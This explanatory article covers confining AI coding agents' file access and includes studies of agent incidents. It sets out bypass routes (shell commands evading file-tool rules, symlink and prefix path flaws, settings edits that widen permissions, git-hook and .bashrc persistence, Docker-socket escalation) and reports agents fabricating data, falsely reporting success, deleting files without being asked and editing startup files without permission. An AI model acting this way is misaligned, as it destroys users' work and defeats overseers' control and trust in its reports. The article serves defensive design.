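# Limiting which files an AI agent can read and write, and preventing persistence and privilege escalation on the host

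## What an agent can do with a user's file access

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools. On a personal computer, agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use tools to read files, edit files and run shell commands. Confining an agent means choosing which files its commands may read and which they may change, then having the computer enforce that choice regardless of what the model outputs. Persistence and privilege escalation can each undo a file limit that held while the agent was running. Persistence is any change that makes code or instructions take effect after the agent's session has ended. Privilege escalation is gaining rights that a process did not start with, up to those of an administrator.

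Running programs that nobody fully trusts is an old problem in computer security, and most methods for confining agents come from work on it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out a new difficulty, which is that an agent has no fixed program to inspect beforehand. The model composes the program one command at a time, partly from text it has just read.

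### How a request becomes a running process

The model only produces text, and a surrounding program called the harness carries out the actions it requests. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this process. At each step, the model either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as running `ls`. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating the cycle until the model stops requesting tools. By Anthropic's definition, the harness supplies file access, shell execution, permission checks and the loop itself, so Claude Code is a harness and Claude is the model inside it.

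UT Austin's course slides *Coding agent fundamentals* trace one agent step through three layers of software. The model outputs a request to run a project's tests, which changes nothing on disk until the harness acts on it. The harness checks the request against its policy and routes it, and the operating system then runs `pytest -q` as a process with "ordinary permissions".

Harnesses usually give an agent two ways to reach a file. Built-in file tools take a path as an argument, so the harness can check the path before doing anything. The shell tool takes an arbitrary command, and checking the command's text is much less effective. For example, `pytest -q` names no files, but the tests it starts may open thousands. The shell tool is also why agents are so broadly useful. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can help with anything a person can do from the command line.

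A user normally starts the agent in its workspace, the directory (most often a project) where the user wants it to work. The UT Austin slides advise checking the launch directory first, because the agent treats it as the project to inspect and change. But the operating system does not confine the agent to that directory just because it was started there.

### Whose rights the process has

Suppose a user called Maya starts an agent on Linux in `/home/maya/shop`, where she keeps the code of a web shop. Every running program is a process, and every process has a user ID, a number that identifies an account. When a process starts another, called its child, the child gets copies of its user and group IDs (Linux man-pages, *credentials(7)*). Maya's user ID therefore passes from her terminal to the harness, then to a shell, to `pytest`, and to any program the tests start.

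Files have an owner, a group and nine permission bits. Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* gives the rule for applying them:

- If the user ID of the process equals the owner's, the first three bits count.
- Otherwise, if one of the groups of the process matches the file's group, the second three count.
- In all other cases the last three count.

In each set of three bits, the first allows reading, the second writing and the third execution. For a directory, the third bit allows looking things up inside it. The administrator account, root, has user ID 0 and bypasses almost all of these checks.

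Maya's private SSH key, the file that logs her in to other machines, normally has permission bits that let its owner read and write it and give everyone else no access. These bits protect the key from other accounts on the computer but not from her agent, because the agent's processes run under her user ID and get the owner's permissions. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks access by comparing the process's user ID with the file owner's, so the result is the same whether Maya typed the command or a model wrote it.

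Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning that a program always holds all of its user's rights, whatever the task. *TClone* (2026), a paper on agents that operate whole desktops, measured how far this access exceeds what tasks need. An unconfined machine exposed more than 400 system calls (the requests that programs make to the kernel) and over 100,000 files. Browser and coding tasks used roughly a quarter of the system calls and orders of magnitude fewer files than the full filesystem contained. Humans doing such tasks also used only a small part of what the machine exposed. This gap is as old as personal computing, but it mattered less when the user started every program.

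One remedy is to give the agent its own account. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a laptop setup in which the agent runs under a separate user ID inside a container. The separate ID lets the firewall treat the agent's traffic differently from the user's. Sharing work becomes somewhat less convenient, because the agent can only read the original project. It works on a copy, and the user fetches its changes by hand at the end of the day.

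### Three sources of harm

Models make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (Su and Wen, 2026) includes a complete example. The task was to split an application log into one file per date. An agent built on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, looked for `log.txt`, which did not exist. It then wrote its own `log.txt` with two invented entries, split those, and reported success, while the real log sat in a subdirectory. Stronger models will make subtler mistakes, but the general pattern is the same in that each command is valid and the agent has permission to run it.

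An attacker can cause this kind of harm deliberately through prompt injection, which hides instructions in content that the agent reads. The agent then follows them as if they were the user's. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), agents are vulnerable because the system prompt, the user's request, tool outputs and file contents all reach one model, which cannot tell them apart and whose output runs with the user's full authority. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) identifies this as the "confused deputy" problem that Norm Hardy described in 1988, in which a privileged program "serves two masters" and cannot keep their authority separate. The agent's two masters are the person who installed it and whatever document or tool description it last retrieved.

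Forbidding agents to follow instructions they find would remove the weakness but also most of their usefulness, because an agent has to read a tool's documentation to learn how to use it. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to dynamic code loading, where a program such as a web browser fetches and runs more code while running. Browsers cannot refuse the new code, so they confine it. Injected steps are also hard to spot individually, because reading a file, changing a configuration and installing a package are all normal work. *AIRGuard* (2026) argues that the right test is whether the user's task justifies the side effect, and that a plausible instruction in a file does not justify it.

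Malicious code in a dependency can do harm even when the model behaves correctly. *Sandlock* (2026) observes that agents routinely run package scripts, build steps and plugins that no human has reviewed. An agent can correctly decide to install a library, and the library's install script then runs as a descendant of the agent's shell, with Maya's user ID. Training the model to resist manipulation doesn't stop such a script, because the script never passes through the model. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* also lists compromised build scripts as a danger, along with social engineering, in which an attacker talks the user into running a harmful command.

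Better models and better detection reduce these risks but do not eliminate them. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a check that correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time, which still lets 1% of attempts through. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made a hundred would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) concludes that explicit constraints should determine an agent's authority, because the model's judgement "may be wrong or manipulated". In its example, permission to fix a failing test should not include permission to change the pipeline that builds and releases the software.

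### Containment as a property

Such a constraint can take the form of a statement about processes, with no mention of what the model intends. Let P be a process together with all its descendants. Let W be the set of paths it may change, and R a further set it may only read. Containment then means

$$\text{writes}(P) \subseteq W, \qquad \text{reads}(P) \subseteq W \cup R.$$

P changes only files in W and reads only files in W or R. Su and Wen set nearly the same limits in the sandbox for their experiments, where a sandbox is a restriction that the operating system enforces on a process and all its descendants. Their W is one working directory per task, and their R is a fixed list of system paths. They also require that P have no network connection and stop after a time limit.

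The statement is useful because it includes the descendants. A rule that covered only the command the model requested would stop applying as soon as that command started another program, as almost every build or test command does.

For Maya, let W be `/home/maya/shop` and let R be `/usr`, where Linux keeps most installed programs and libraries. Five paths show the effect.

| Path | What it is | Rights the agent inherits from Maya | Rights under containment |
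|---|---|---|---|
| `/home/maya/shop/src/cart.py` | Source code of the shop | Read, write | Read, write |
| `/usr/bin/python3` | The Python interpreter | Read, run | Read, run |
| `/home/maya/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Private SSH key | Read, write | None |
| `/home/maya/.bashrc` | Commands her shell runs whenever she opens a terminal | Read, write | None |
| `/home/maya/shop/.git/hooks/pre-commit` | A script that the version-control program git runs before each commit | Read, write | Read, write |

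The agent can no longer access the key or the shell's startup file, and ordinary work on the shop is unaffected. The agent can still write to the git script, because the script is inside W.

Containment also does not protect the contents of the working directory, W. In Su and Wen's log example, every write fell inside W, so the property held even though the agent produced a worthless result. An agent can also delete Maya's whole project without breaking the rule, so Su and Wen add a separate filter that rejects commands matching patterns of recursive deletion.

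Real products satisfy the property only in part. One example is the Claude Code sandbox, which is off by default, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Once the user turns it on, shell commands and the processes they start can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. This is a reasonable W. But by default they can read every file on the computer, including credential files, except those in certain denied directories. R therefore covers nearly everything, and a command could read Maya's SSH key but not change it.

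P is also smaller than it looks. The built-in file tools follow the harness's permission rules and run outside the sandbox. Hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments) and local MCP servers (helper programs that offer the agent extra tools) also run outside it, and Anthropic states that they have the user's full access. To assess a claim that an agent "is sandboxed", a reader therefore needs to know which of the agent's processes belong to P and how large R is.

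### Code that runs later, and rules that change

The definition covers only P and its descendants. Suppose the agent's command rewrites the `pre-commit` script, and Git runs the script two days later when Maya commits her own work. This Git process descends from Maya's terminal, so it can read and write anything she can, and nothing has violated containment. This is a form of persistence, and an agent can achieve it in the same way through cron, the Linux scheduler that starts commands at set times. When a command's time limit expires, Su and Wen's sandbox kills every process the command started. That stops background jobs but leaves files in place, so it doesn't prevent this kind of persistence.

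Escalation breaks the other assumption in the definition, that W and R stay fixed. If the settings file that defines W is inside W, a command can add a directory to W. The existing rules allow that edit, and the next command can write to the added directory too. For this reason, Anthropic's sandbox denies writes to Claude Code's settings files, even inside the working directory. According to the documentation, a command that could edit those files could grant itself permissions or add a hook that runs outside the sandbox.

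A process can also gain rights from the operating system. User IDs normally pass from parent to child unchanged, but Linux allows a program file to carry a set-user-ID mark, which makes the program run with the identity of the file's owner instead of the person who started it. `sudo`, which root owns, is a familiar example. Su and Wen's sandbox sets the Linux flag `no_new_privs`, which stops a process and its descendants from gaining rights by running another program.

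An agent can sometimes escalate its privileges without taking on a new identity, by asking a service that already has more rights to act for it. Anthropic warns that access to the socket of Docker, a program that manages containers, effectively grants access to the host. The Docker service started before the agent and is not a descendant of the agent's process, so limits on what that process can read and write do not apply to the service.

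### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic's documentation says that effective sandboxing requires limits on both file and network access. A compromised agent with unrestricted network access could send out sensitive files such as SSH keys. If only its network access were limited, it could plant a backdoor in system resources to gain network access.

A command that can write to any file but has no network access can add a line to Maya's `.bashrc`, and the next terminal she opens will run that line with her full network access. Claude Code has a setting that turns off file limits but keeps network limits, and Anthropic warns that it carries this risk. Anthropic adds that locking the list of permitted domains reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the lock applies only to commands inside the sandbox.

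Tight network rules with a wide read scope also fail, but more slowly. A command with no network connection can still copy a secret into a project file, and Maya may later publish the project. Agents are rarely cut off from the network completely, because they need to download packages. Harnesses instead allow a list of domains, and Anthropic cautions that a broad entry such as `github.com` can let data out.

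A network limit on the shell also leaves the harness's own connections open. Whatever a command prints goes back into the prompt, and if the model runs on a provider's servers, the text is sent there. In Claude Code, the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not restrict the built-in tool for fetching web pages, so an injected instruction could in principle have the agent read a key through the shell and place it in a web address for the tool to fetch. Permission rules on the tool may stop that, but a read scope that excludes the key prevents the shell from reading it at all.

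## What has gone wrong: evidence from 290 reports

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first systematic study of agents misusing their access to files. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for settings that let an agent run every command without asking. The paper, published at the operating systems conference SOSP, also proposes a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

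### How the researchers collected and labelled the reports

Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, leaving out duplicates and any case in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Most (205) are issues on GitHub, where users report faults to a program's developers. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, mainly Claude Code (97), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and Copilot (28).

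The 290 reports fall into three categories, based on how much each one established. 158 are incidents, in which harm occurred. Another 49 are exploits, in which someone demonstrated a path of attack. The other 83 are weaknesses, which are flaws whose effect nobody had demonstrated.

The researchers first read 100 reports by hand to define the labels for impact and cause. An AI agent then labelled all 290. Its labels served as a check on the first 100 reports and as drafts for the other 190. The researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions as they went. The labels therefore depend partly on a model's reading of the reports, which are often short, one-sided complaints.

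### What happened to the files

The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row of the table omits reports that lack the information for that row, so the row totals differ.

| Question | Share of reports with a known answer |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote over files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where did the harm fall? | Inside the project 58%, system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets outside the project 13% |
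| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, recognized the harm and apologized 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only in part 17%, not at all 23% |

The damage from overwriting is easy to underestimate because the file still exists. Agents replaced source code with placeholder stubs, truncated files to zero bytes and replaced real data with invented data.

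An agent's own account is an unreliable warning that something has gone wrong. In 79% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it either carried on or described events falsely. After the agent reported no problems, one Copilot user found that a file had been emptied.

Recovery failed wholly or partly in 40% of cases, and it depended largely on whether a copy existed. Git could often restore code that the user had committed (saved to the project's history), but not uncommitted work. A leaked password cannot be made secret again.

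### Accidents outside the project

In December 2025 a Claude Code user lost most of the files on a Mac. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, published the agent's explanation of the command that deleted them. The command listed three project folders to delete, followed by the shorthand for the user's home directory, and the shell deleted all four. If the agent's write access had been limited to the project, the operating system would have blocked the fourth deletion and allowed the other three.

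A report from October 2025 shows how little ordinary file permissions do to protect a user's own files from an agent. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* recounts that Claude Code started a recursive deletion at the top of a Linux filesystem. The log showed thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system directories, which belonged to root. Permissions did not protect the user's own files, and the agent deleted them.

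In another case, Anthropic's Cowork agent lost 110 sensitive legal documents without running a malformed command. The user kept the documents in iCloud, Apple's online storage, and the local files were empty placeholders for content held on Apple's servers. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals, following a normal procedure for moving files. If the user's task was to reorganize that folder, the agent would have needed write access to it, so a limit on where the agent could write would not have prevented the loss.

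### Accidents inside the project

A write scope would not have helped the Gemini CLI user who lost 11.5 hours of uncommitted work either. Without being told to, the agent ran two Git commands, one that deletes files Git doesn't track and one that returns tracked files to their last committed state. Both commands changed only the project, and the agent needed write access to the project to do its job.

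*Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a forum post about Google's Antigravity, describes an agent that wrote a script to edit many files at once. The script opened each file for writing before reading it, which erased the contents. This emptied about 54 source files, and the harness's undo function did not restore them. The agent had reported a successful build, but that build ran before the script did.

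Git history is also an unsafe backup if it is stored in the same directory as the project's files. In one of the study's cases, Claude Code ran a delete command from the top of a project instead of from its build folder, removing the Git directory and more than 76 commits that the user had not yet copied to another machine.

### Causes overlap

Zhong and colleagues assigned causes to all 290 reports, and one report can have several. The harness contributed to 218, the model to 168 and the user's handling of approvals to 105.

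One Cursor case involved both a model error and a harness failure. The agent issued a deletion command with broken quotation marks, which wiped more than 350 GB from the user's D: drive. The user had turned on Cursor's protections against deleting files and touching files outside the project, but they did not stop the shell command.

**The model.** In 130 reports the model took a wrong action, such as deleting files when the user had asked it to archive them. In 56 it failed to follow explicit instructions. In 28 of those 56, the instruction was no longer in the model's context because harnesses shorten long sessions. A better model alone would not fix this, since it cannot follow an instruction it no longer has. Prompt injection accounts for only 21 reports.

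The harness's guardrails failed in 147 reports. The most common failure, in 77 reports, was that rules on the built-in file tools did not apply to the shell, so an agent could use the shell to open a file that the tools had refused. Filters on shell commands failed in 52 reports because they check a command's text, not its effect. In another 41, a sandbox blocked legitimate work or allowed harm within its limits. Static permission policies that were too loose or too strict contributed to the problems in 130 reports.

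In 80 reports, the harness ran actions without asking for approval, often because the user had grown tired of approving them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the command.

The harness figure includes test suites and builds that a sandbox wrongly blocked, and it covers the 83 weaknesses as well as the cases of real or demonstrated harm, so it does not mean that harnesses caused 218 losses. But most of these reports describe a control that someone relied on and that either failed or blocked legitimate work.

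### What the figures cannot show

People rarely file an issue when an agent behaves well, and nobody knows how many agent sessions took place over the same period. The study therefore cannot show how likely a session is to end in harm, and it cannot rank products. Claude Code had 97 reports and Copilot had 28, but the difference may reflect the number of users, how they use the agent, or where they complain.

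A report is also an uneven unit. At least three reports concern a single faulty release of the Cline harness, while one report about Codex on Windows mentions at least eight other users with the same loss. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, tested how much such counts depend on who publishes. Among 336 records of generative systems that took some action, 24% involved real harm. After they removed the ten largest sources, the share rose to 40%. (Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.)

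The low count for prompt injection is particularly hard to interpret because users may never notice a stolen password the way they notice a missing home directory. In the 8% of cases where the victim remained unaware, security researchers made the report. Real thefts that neither the victim nor a researcher noticed are missing from the count.

The reports stop in March 2026, and newer models have since replaced many of those involved. Better models could make some of these accidents rarer, but the study cannot measure that effect.

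### Evidence from later in 2026

Newer models have caused the same kind of accident. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a developer, Sebastien Guillemot, who wanted a script to clean up temporary files left by agents. Claude Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would refuse to delete his home directory, and the check correctly flagged the directory as dangerous. The test's own cleanup step then reused the variable holding the directory's path and deleted the directory. Guillemot recovered most of his data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a similar loss in which the agent mistook a home directory for a temporary backup.

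In another case, a developer told Claude Code to work on copies and leave his live files alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the old test folder contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to other locations. The agent's cleanup followed them and deleted 48,218 live files. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* adds that the script guarded against symbolic links, which are similar pointers, but not junctions. The deletion took 103 seconds, too little time for most people to notice and stop it.

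*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader range of agents, including those that browse, send mail or make payments. It found 199 eligible incidents, 63 from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. The rise may partly reflect wider use of agents. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm outside a test or demonstration, 62 involved no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. Both this study and the earlier one point to the importance of accidents, but both draw on public reports and share their biases. Wang and colleagues also compared 253 collected reports with more detailed sources. They corrected 76, and the sources contradicted 2 more.

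The paper's main contribution is an experiment that rebuilt 96 incidents offline, nearly all with a control that lacked only the alleged cause. One rebuild was based on a July 2025 incident in which the Replit coding agent deleted a company's live database. In the rebuilt project, running the tests wipes the live records, while in the control the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the rebuilt project and in none of the control sessions.

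Across all the rebuilds, five models from four companies repeated the harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, against at most 1% in the controls. Every rebuild contains a known hazard, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 rebuilds it could complete, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same rebuilds. It did not repeat the iCloud deletion, which at least four of the earlier models did. Newer models may therefore avoid particular hazards, but 12% is still too high to let agents run without limits.

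*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) is a benchmark that counts changes the task didn't call for. Coding agents made unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59% of cases and created unrequested files in up to 10%, depending on the agent and task. Many such changes would be harmless, but the results suggest that unrequested edits inside a project are common even when the agent appears to have completed its task.

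### What the rules have to stop

The study's figures on where harm fell give a rough order of priority by frequency.

1. **Destruction inside the project (58%).** This is the largest group, and a write scope cannot prevent it. Read-only rules can protect parts of the project that the task doesn't require. For the rest, the user needs copies that the agent cannot change.
2. **Writes and deletions elsewhere on the computer (29%).** This group combines system files with the user's other files and includes the lost home directories. A write scope addresses it directly, provided that it binds every program the shell starts.
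3. **Access to secrets (at least 13%).** The 13% counts only secrets outside the project. Leaks make up 17% of cases by type of operation, and some involve password files inside the project, so a read scope needs exceptions there too. As the Replit rebuild shows, a stored password can also give an agent the means to destroy data on another machine.
4. **Changes that run later or loosen the agent's limits (not counted).** None of the study's categories measures persistence or privilege escalation, but individual reports describe both kinds of change. One Cursor agent edited a shell startup file without permission. In a demonstrated attack on Copilot, injected instructions changed the editor's settings so that it stopped asking for approval. The evidence on frequency is thin, but a single change of this kind can remove every other limit.

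## Choosing where the rules are enforced

A file rule can be placed in the instructions to the model, the harness's built-in file tools, a filter on shell commands, or the operating system. Each of these four places covers different ways of accessing the file, even if the rule is worded the same in all of them.

### One forbidden read, four places to stop it

Suppose Maya doesn't want the agent to read her private SSH key, `/home/maya/.ssh/id_ed25519`. While working on the shop, the agent fetches a web page that contains a hidden instruction to read the key.

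Maya could forbid this in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code adds to the model's prompt. The model then has two conflicting instructions and may follow either. If it requests the read, the harness does not check `CLAUDE.md` before carrying it out. Anthropic states that such instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents like OpenClaw, which work across a user's files, mail and calendar. Security guidance in their instruction files acts only through the model, so later text can override it. The model can also ignore an instruction when there is no attacker, as it did in 38 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

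A path check in the file tools is more reliable. If Maya adds a deny rule for `~/.ssh` and the agent calls the Read tool on the key, the harness compares the path with the rule and refuses the call, whatever the web page persuaded the model to do. But the agent can then use the shell tool to run `cat` on the same path, which bypasses the check because it only runs when the Read tool is called.

The harness can also inspect the command's text. Claude Code applies its Read deny rules to file commands it recognizes, such as `cat`, `head` and `sed`, so it would refuse this command. According to Anthropic, the rules don't apply to a recursive search that never names the file, or to a Python script that opens the file directly.

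The operating system can stop all three commands. `cat`, the search and the script each need a system call to open the key, and a sandbox that denies reads of `~/.ssh` makes the kernel reject that call. Harnesses use bubblewrap or Landlock for this on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. The rule now applies to opening the file, which is what Maya wanted to prevent. But it applies only to processes inside the sandbox, and the Read tool may run outside it.

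### Checking where a path leads

A path check is harder than it looks because the tool receives the path as a text argument, but the rule applies to a location on disk.

Say the agent may use `/work/app` but not `/work/app-old`. A program that only tests whether the requested path starts with the characters `/work/app` will accept `/work/app-old/keys.txt`. The check should compare whole directory names instead. A path with components $p_1, \dots, p_m$ lies inside a directory with components $d_1, \dots, d_n$ exactly when

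$$m \ge n \quad\text{and}\quad p_i = d_i \text{ for every } i \le n.$$

Here $d_2$ is `app` and $p_2$ is `app-old`, so the file is outside.

Even this comparison fails if the program applies it to the path as written. `/work/app/../app-old/keys.txt` has the right first two components, but `..` means "go up one directory", so the path leads outside `/work/app`. The program must resolve the path to its real location before comparing it.

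Resolving a path also follows symbolic links, which are small files that redirect to another path. In an example from UT Austin's slides on agent permissions, an agent is allowed to read `/repo` and requests `exports/latest`, which is inside `/repo` but links to `/private/payroll`. After resolving the link, the harness can reject the request because the target is outside `/repo`. An agent with write access to a project can create such links, and a downloaded project may already contain some.

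Claude Code checks both the requested path and the file it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. If a link in Maya's project points to her SSH key, a rule allowing access to the project therefore doesn't cover the link, but a rule denying access to the key does. Before version 2.1.268, a deny rule written through a linked directory did not cover the same files under their real path. For example, on macOS, where `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`, a deny rule for `/etc` could fail to block a request for `/private/etc`.

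A program can also open a file it never checked if another process swaps a directory for a link after the program checks the path but before it opens the file. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use race. It can happen on Maya's laptop without any outside access, because an agent's shell commands can leave a process running in the background.

The documentation for Zed, a code editor with its own agent, explains that a path refers to a location where a file might exist, so it can lead to different files at different times. Linux identifies the file itself by its inode, the filesystem's record of it. Opening a file gives the program a file descriptor, a handle that stays attached to one inode even if the path later leads to another file. A program can therefore open the file, check where the descriptor leads, and read through that same descriptor. Zed pins the paths in its sandbox this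 way. The method is less certain for Windows files opened through WSL, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows, because holding the Linux inode doesn't necessarily pin the Windows file behind it. Zed's developers could not exploit this in testing, but they found no documentation that rules out an exploit.

### Two flaws in the MCP filesystem server

The MCP filesystem server is a program that gives an agent file tools that work only in directories the user has listed. Two advisories from July 1, 2025 describe ways around that limit. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported both.

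CVE-2025-53110 is the prefix mistake. According to OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), which reproduces GitHub's advisory, the server could allow access to unintended files if their paths began with the same characters as an allowed directory's path. The advisory rates the severity 7.3 out of 10.

CVE-2025-53109 involves symbolic links, and NIST's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) classifies it as "Improper Link Resolution Before File Access". The server had code to resolve links, but Wiz's *CVE-2025-53109* traces the flaw to that code's error handling, which allowed the check to be bypassed completely. Wiz rates the severity at 8.4. A safer check fails closed, which means it refuses a request when it cannot determine where the path leads. Claude Code's Read, Edit and Write tools now do this.

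Version 2025.7.1 of the server fixes both flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) link to the corresponding code changes. The sources disagree about which older release, 0.6.3 or 0.6.4, was the first safe one, so users should install 2025.7.1 or later.

Both mistakes were small, but they mattered because the server had far more access than it was supposed to give the agent. Once the check failed, nothing else protected the user's files. Pirch and colleagues found that the four OpenClaw-style agents they examined have a similar design, enforcing file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. An operating-system limit on the server process would have contained both flaws. Claude Code's shell sandbox would not have helped, because local MCP servers run outside it.

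### Why command filters miss effects

The files a command touches depend on both its text and the state of the computer when it runs. To be safe, a filter that checks only the text would have to reject every command that could touch a forbidden file in some possible state. That would rule out `pytest -q`, because the tests can contain any code and the agent may have just edited them. A usable filter therefore has to let some harmful runs through.

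Many commands can also have the same effect, so a list of forbidden commands is always incomplete. Zhong and colleagues list `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete` and Python's `os.remove` as ways to delete a file, and there are many more. A list of permitted commands allows more than it seems to, because one command can have many effects. `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code the script contains, and some options make an apparently harmless program write files or start another program.

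Developers have put a lot of work into these lists anyway. Zhong and colleagues recorded the following defaults in six harnesses. "Fallback" means the harness offers to rerun a failed command without the sandbox.

| Harness | Built-in tools outside the project | Default command rules | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Ask to read, deny writes | 120 | On, with fallback |
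| OpenCode | Ask | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Deny | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Deny | 122 | Optional |

Codex's 120 rules take up 4,700 lines of code, and Copilot's 122 take up 5,600. Much of the difficulty is in parsing. Claude Code splits a command at operators such as `&&`, looks inside nested commands, and strips wrappers such as `timeout` before it compares the text with its rules. Even so, a rule against `git push` doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic tells users that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Parsers also break. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) cites a March 2026 regression that made Claude Code compare only the first part of a chained command with the deny list.

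Of the 290 reports, 147 described a guardrail failure. Of those, 77 involved the shell loophole, in which a rule on the built-in tools does not cover the shell, and 52 involved a filter that misjudged a command's effect.

Filters are still useful because they can distinguish between commands that the kernel treats alike. Deleting `build/` and deleting `src/` are both permitted writes inside Maya's project, but only deleting `src/` is likely to be a mistake. Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking the user, but a recognized `rm` command on a critical path still goes through the normal permission checks.

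### Which tools the sandbox covers

According to Anthropic's documentation in May 2026, Claude Code's sandbox covered only Bash commands and their child processes. Anthropic has since added PowerShell commands and commands run by the Monitor tool, but the sandbox still doesn't cover the built-in file tools.

If Maya adds her key to `denyRead`, the sandbox's list of unreadable paths, `cat` can no longer open it, but the Read tool still can. A Read deny rule in the permission settings applies to the file tools. Claude Code also adds the rule's path to the sandbox's configuration, so with the sandbox on, the kernel enforces the rule against shell commands too. Anthropic also documents a newer setting, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, that restricts both the file tools and sandboxed commands.

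The two controls also differ in who can loosen them. The University of Vermont notes in its August 2026 guide to Claude Code that users cannot override an administrator's deny rule but can add exceptions that expand read access in the sandbox.

Like Claude Code, Zed sandboxes only some of its agent's tools, in its case the terminal and web-fetching tools. Its language servers, which analyze code as the user types, also run outside the sandbox. Some of them execute code from the project, so an agent could write a file from inside the sandbox that a language server then runs with the user's full access.

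Putting the whole harness inside the boundary closes the gap. Anthropic compares several ways to do this, including containers and virtual machines, and in each the limits also cover file tools, MCP servers and hooks. But the boundary must then allow access to whatever the harness needs, such as its settings, its login and a connection to the model's provider. A shell command in the same container may be able to reach those too, unless the shell runs inside a second, tighter sandbox.

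### File access as a capability in a programming language

Zhou and colleagues propose instead that the agent write programs in a language that cannot express a forbidden file access. They built their system, ELBA, in Haskell, where a program's type records which outside effects the program may have. The agent responds with a Haskell program rather than a shell command. A type checker examines the program before it runs, and if the check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.

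For files, the researchers define a type of program that can only read and write through values of type `Path`. Each `Path` is a capability, an unforgeable token that grants access to one directory and everything below it. The agent cannot make a `Path` from text. It can only narrow one it was given, for example from the project directory to a file inside it.

If Maya's agent held a `Path` for `/home/maya/shop`, a program that tried to read the text `"/home/maya/.ssh/id_ed25519"` would fail the type check, because text is not a `Path`. A program that tried to reach files outside the project through `..` or a symbolic link would fail when it ran, because the library resolves each narrowed path and rejects anything outside. The type checker cannot catch this before the program runs, so the library has to handle links and races as carefully as any other path check does.

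Capabilities can limit access more finely than an operating-system sandbox, which usually confines a process to a list of directories fixed in advance. An agent can start a subagent and pass it a token for a single folder, and the subagent cannot widen that access. A token can also cover files that are not grouped by directory, such as all the files on one Git branch.

But the guarantee holds only if the whole application, including the code around the agent, is written in the same typed language. Maya's shop is written in Python. If ELBA gave the agent a function that ran `pytest`, the tests would run as an ordinary process that Haskell's types don't restrict, so Maya would still need a sandbox for it. Zhou and colleagues describe their approach as complementary to operating-system defenses.

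Strict policies also block useful work. One experiment forced subagents to obey injected instructions in 735 simulated attacks. With policies on, ELBA resisted all of them, but the number of tasks completed under attack fell from 557 to 312 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 558 to 338 with GPT 5.4. Those policies restricted what an agent could do after reading untrusted data, not which files it could access, so the figures are only weak evidence of how much useful work file capabilities would block.

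### Choosing a layer

The operating system is the best place to start enforcing a rule that must hold against unreviewed code, because it is the only one of the four places that covers every program the shell launches. Maya's SSH key also needs a deny rule in the file tools, unless the whole harness is inside the boundary.

| Where the rule sits | What it catches | What it misses | When to use it |
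|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Actions that a cooperative model can avoid | Injected or ignored instructions, and scripts that never pass through the model | For preferences, and to explain limits that another layer enforces |
| Path checks in file tools | Forbidden reads and edits through those tools | Files opened by shell commands or other helpers, and flaws in handling prefixes, links or timing | For every secret, if the sandbox covers only the shell |
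| Command filters | Familiar forms of risky commands, including deletions inside the project | Other commands with the same effect, and code hidden in scripts | To ask before a deletion or a `git push` |
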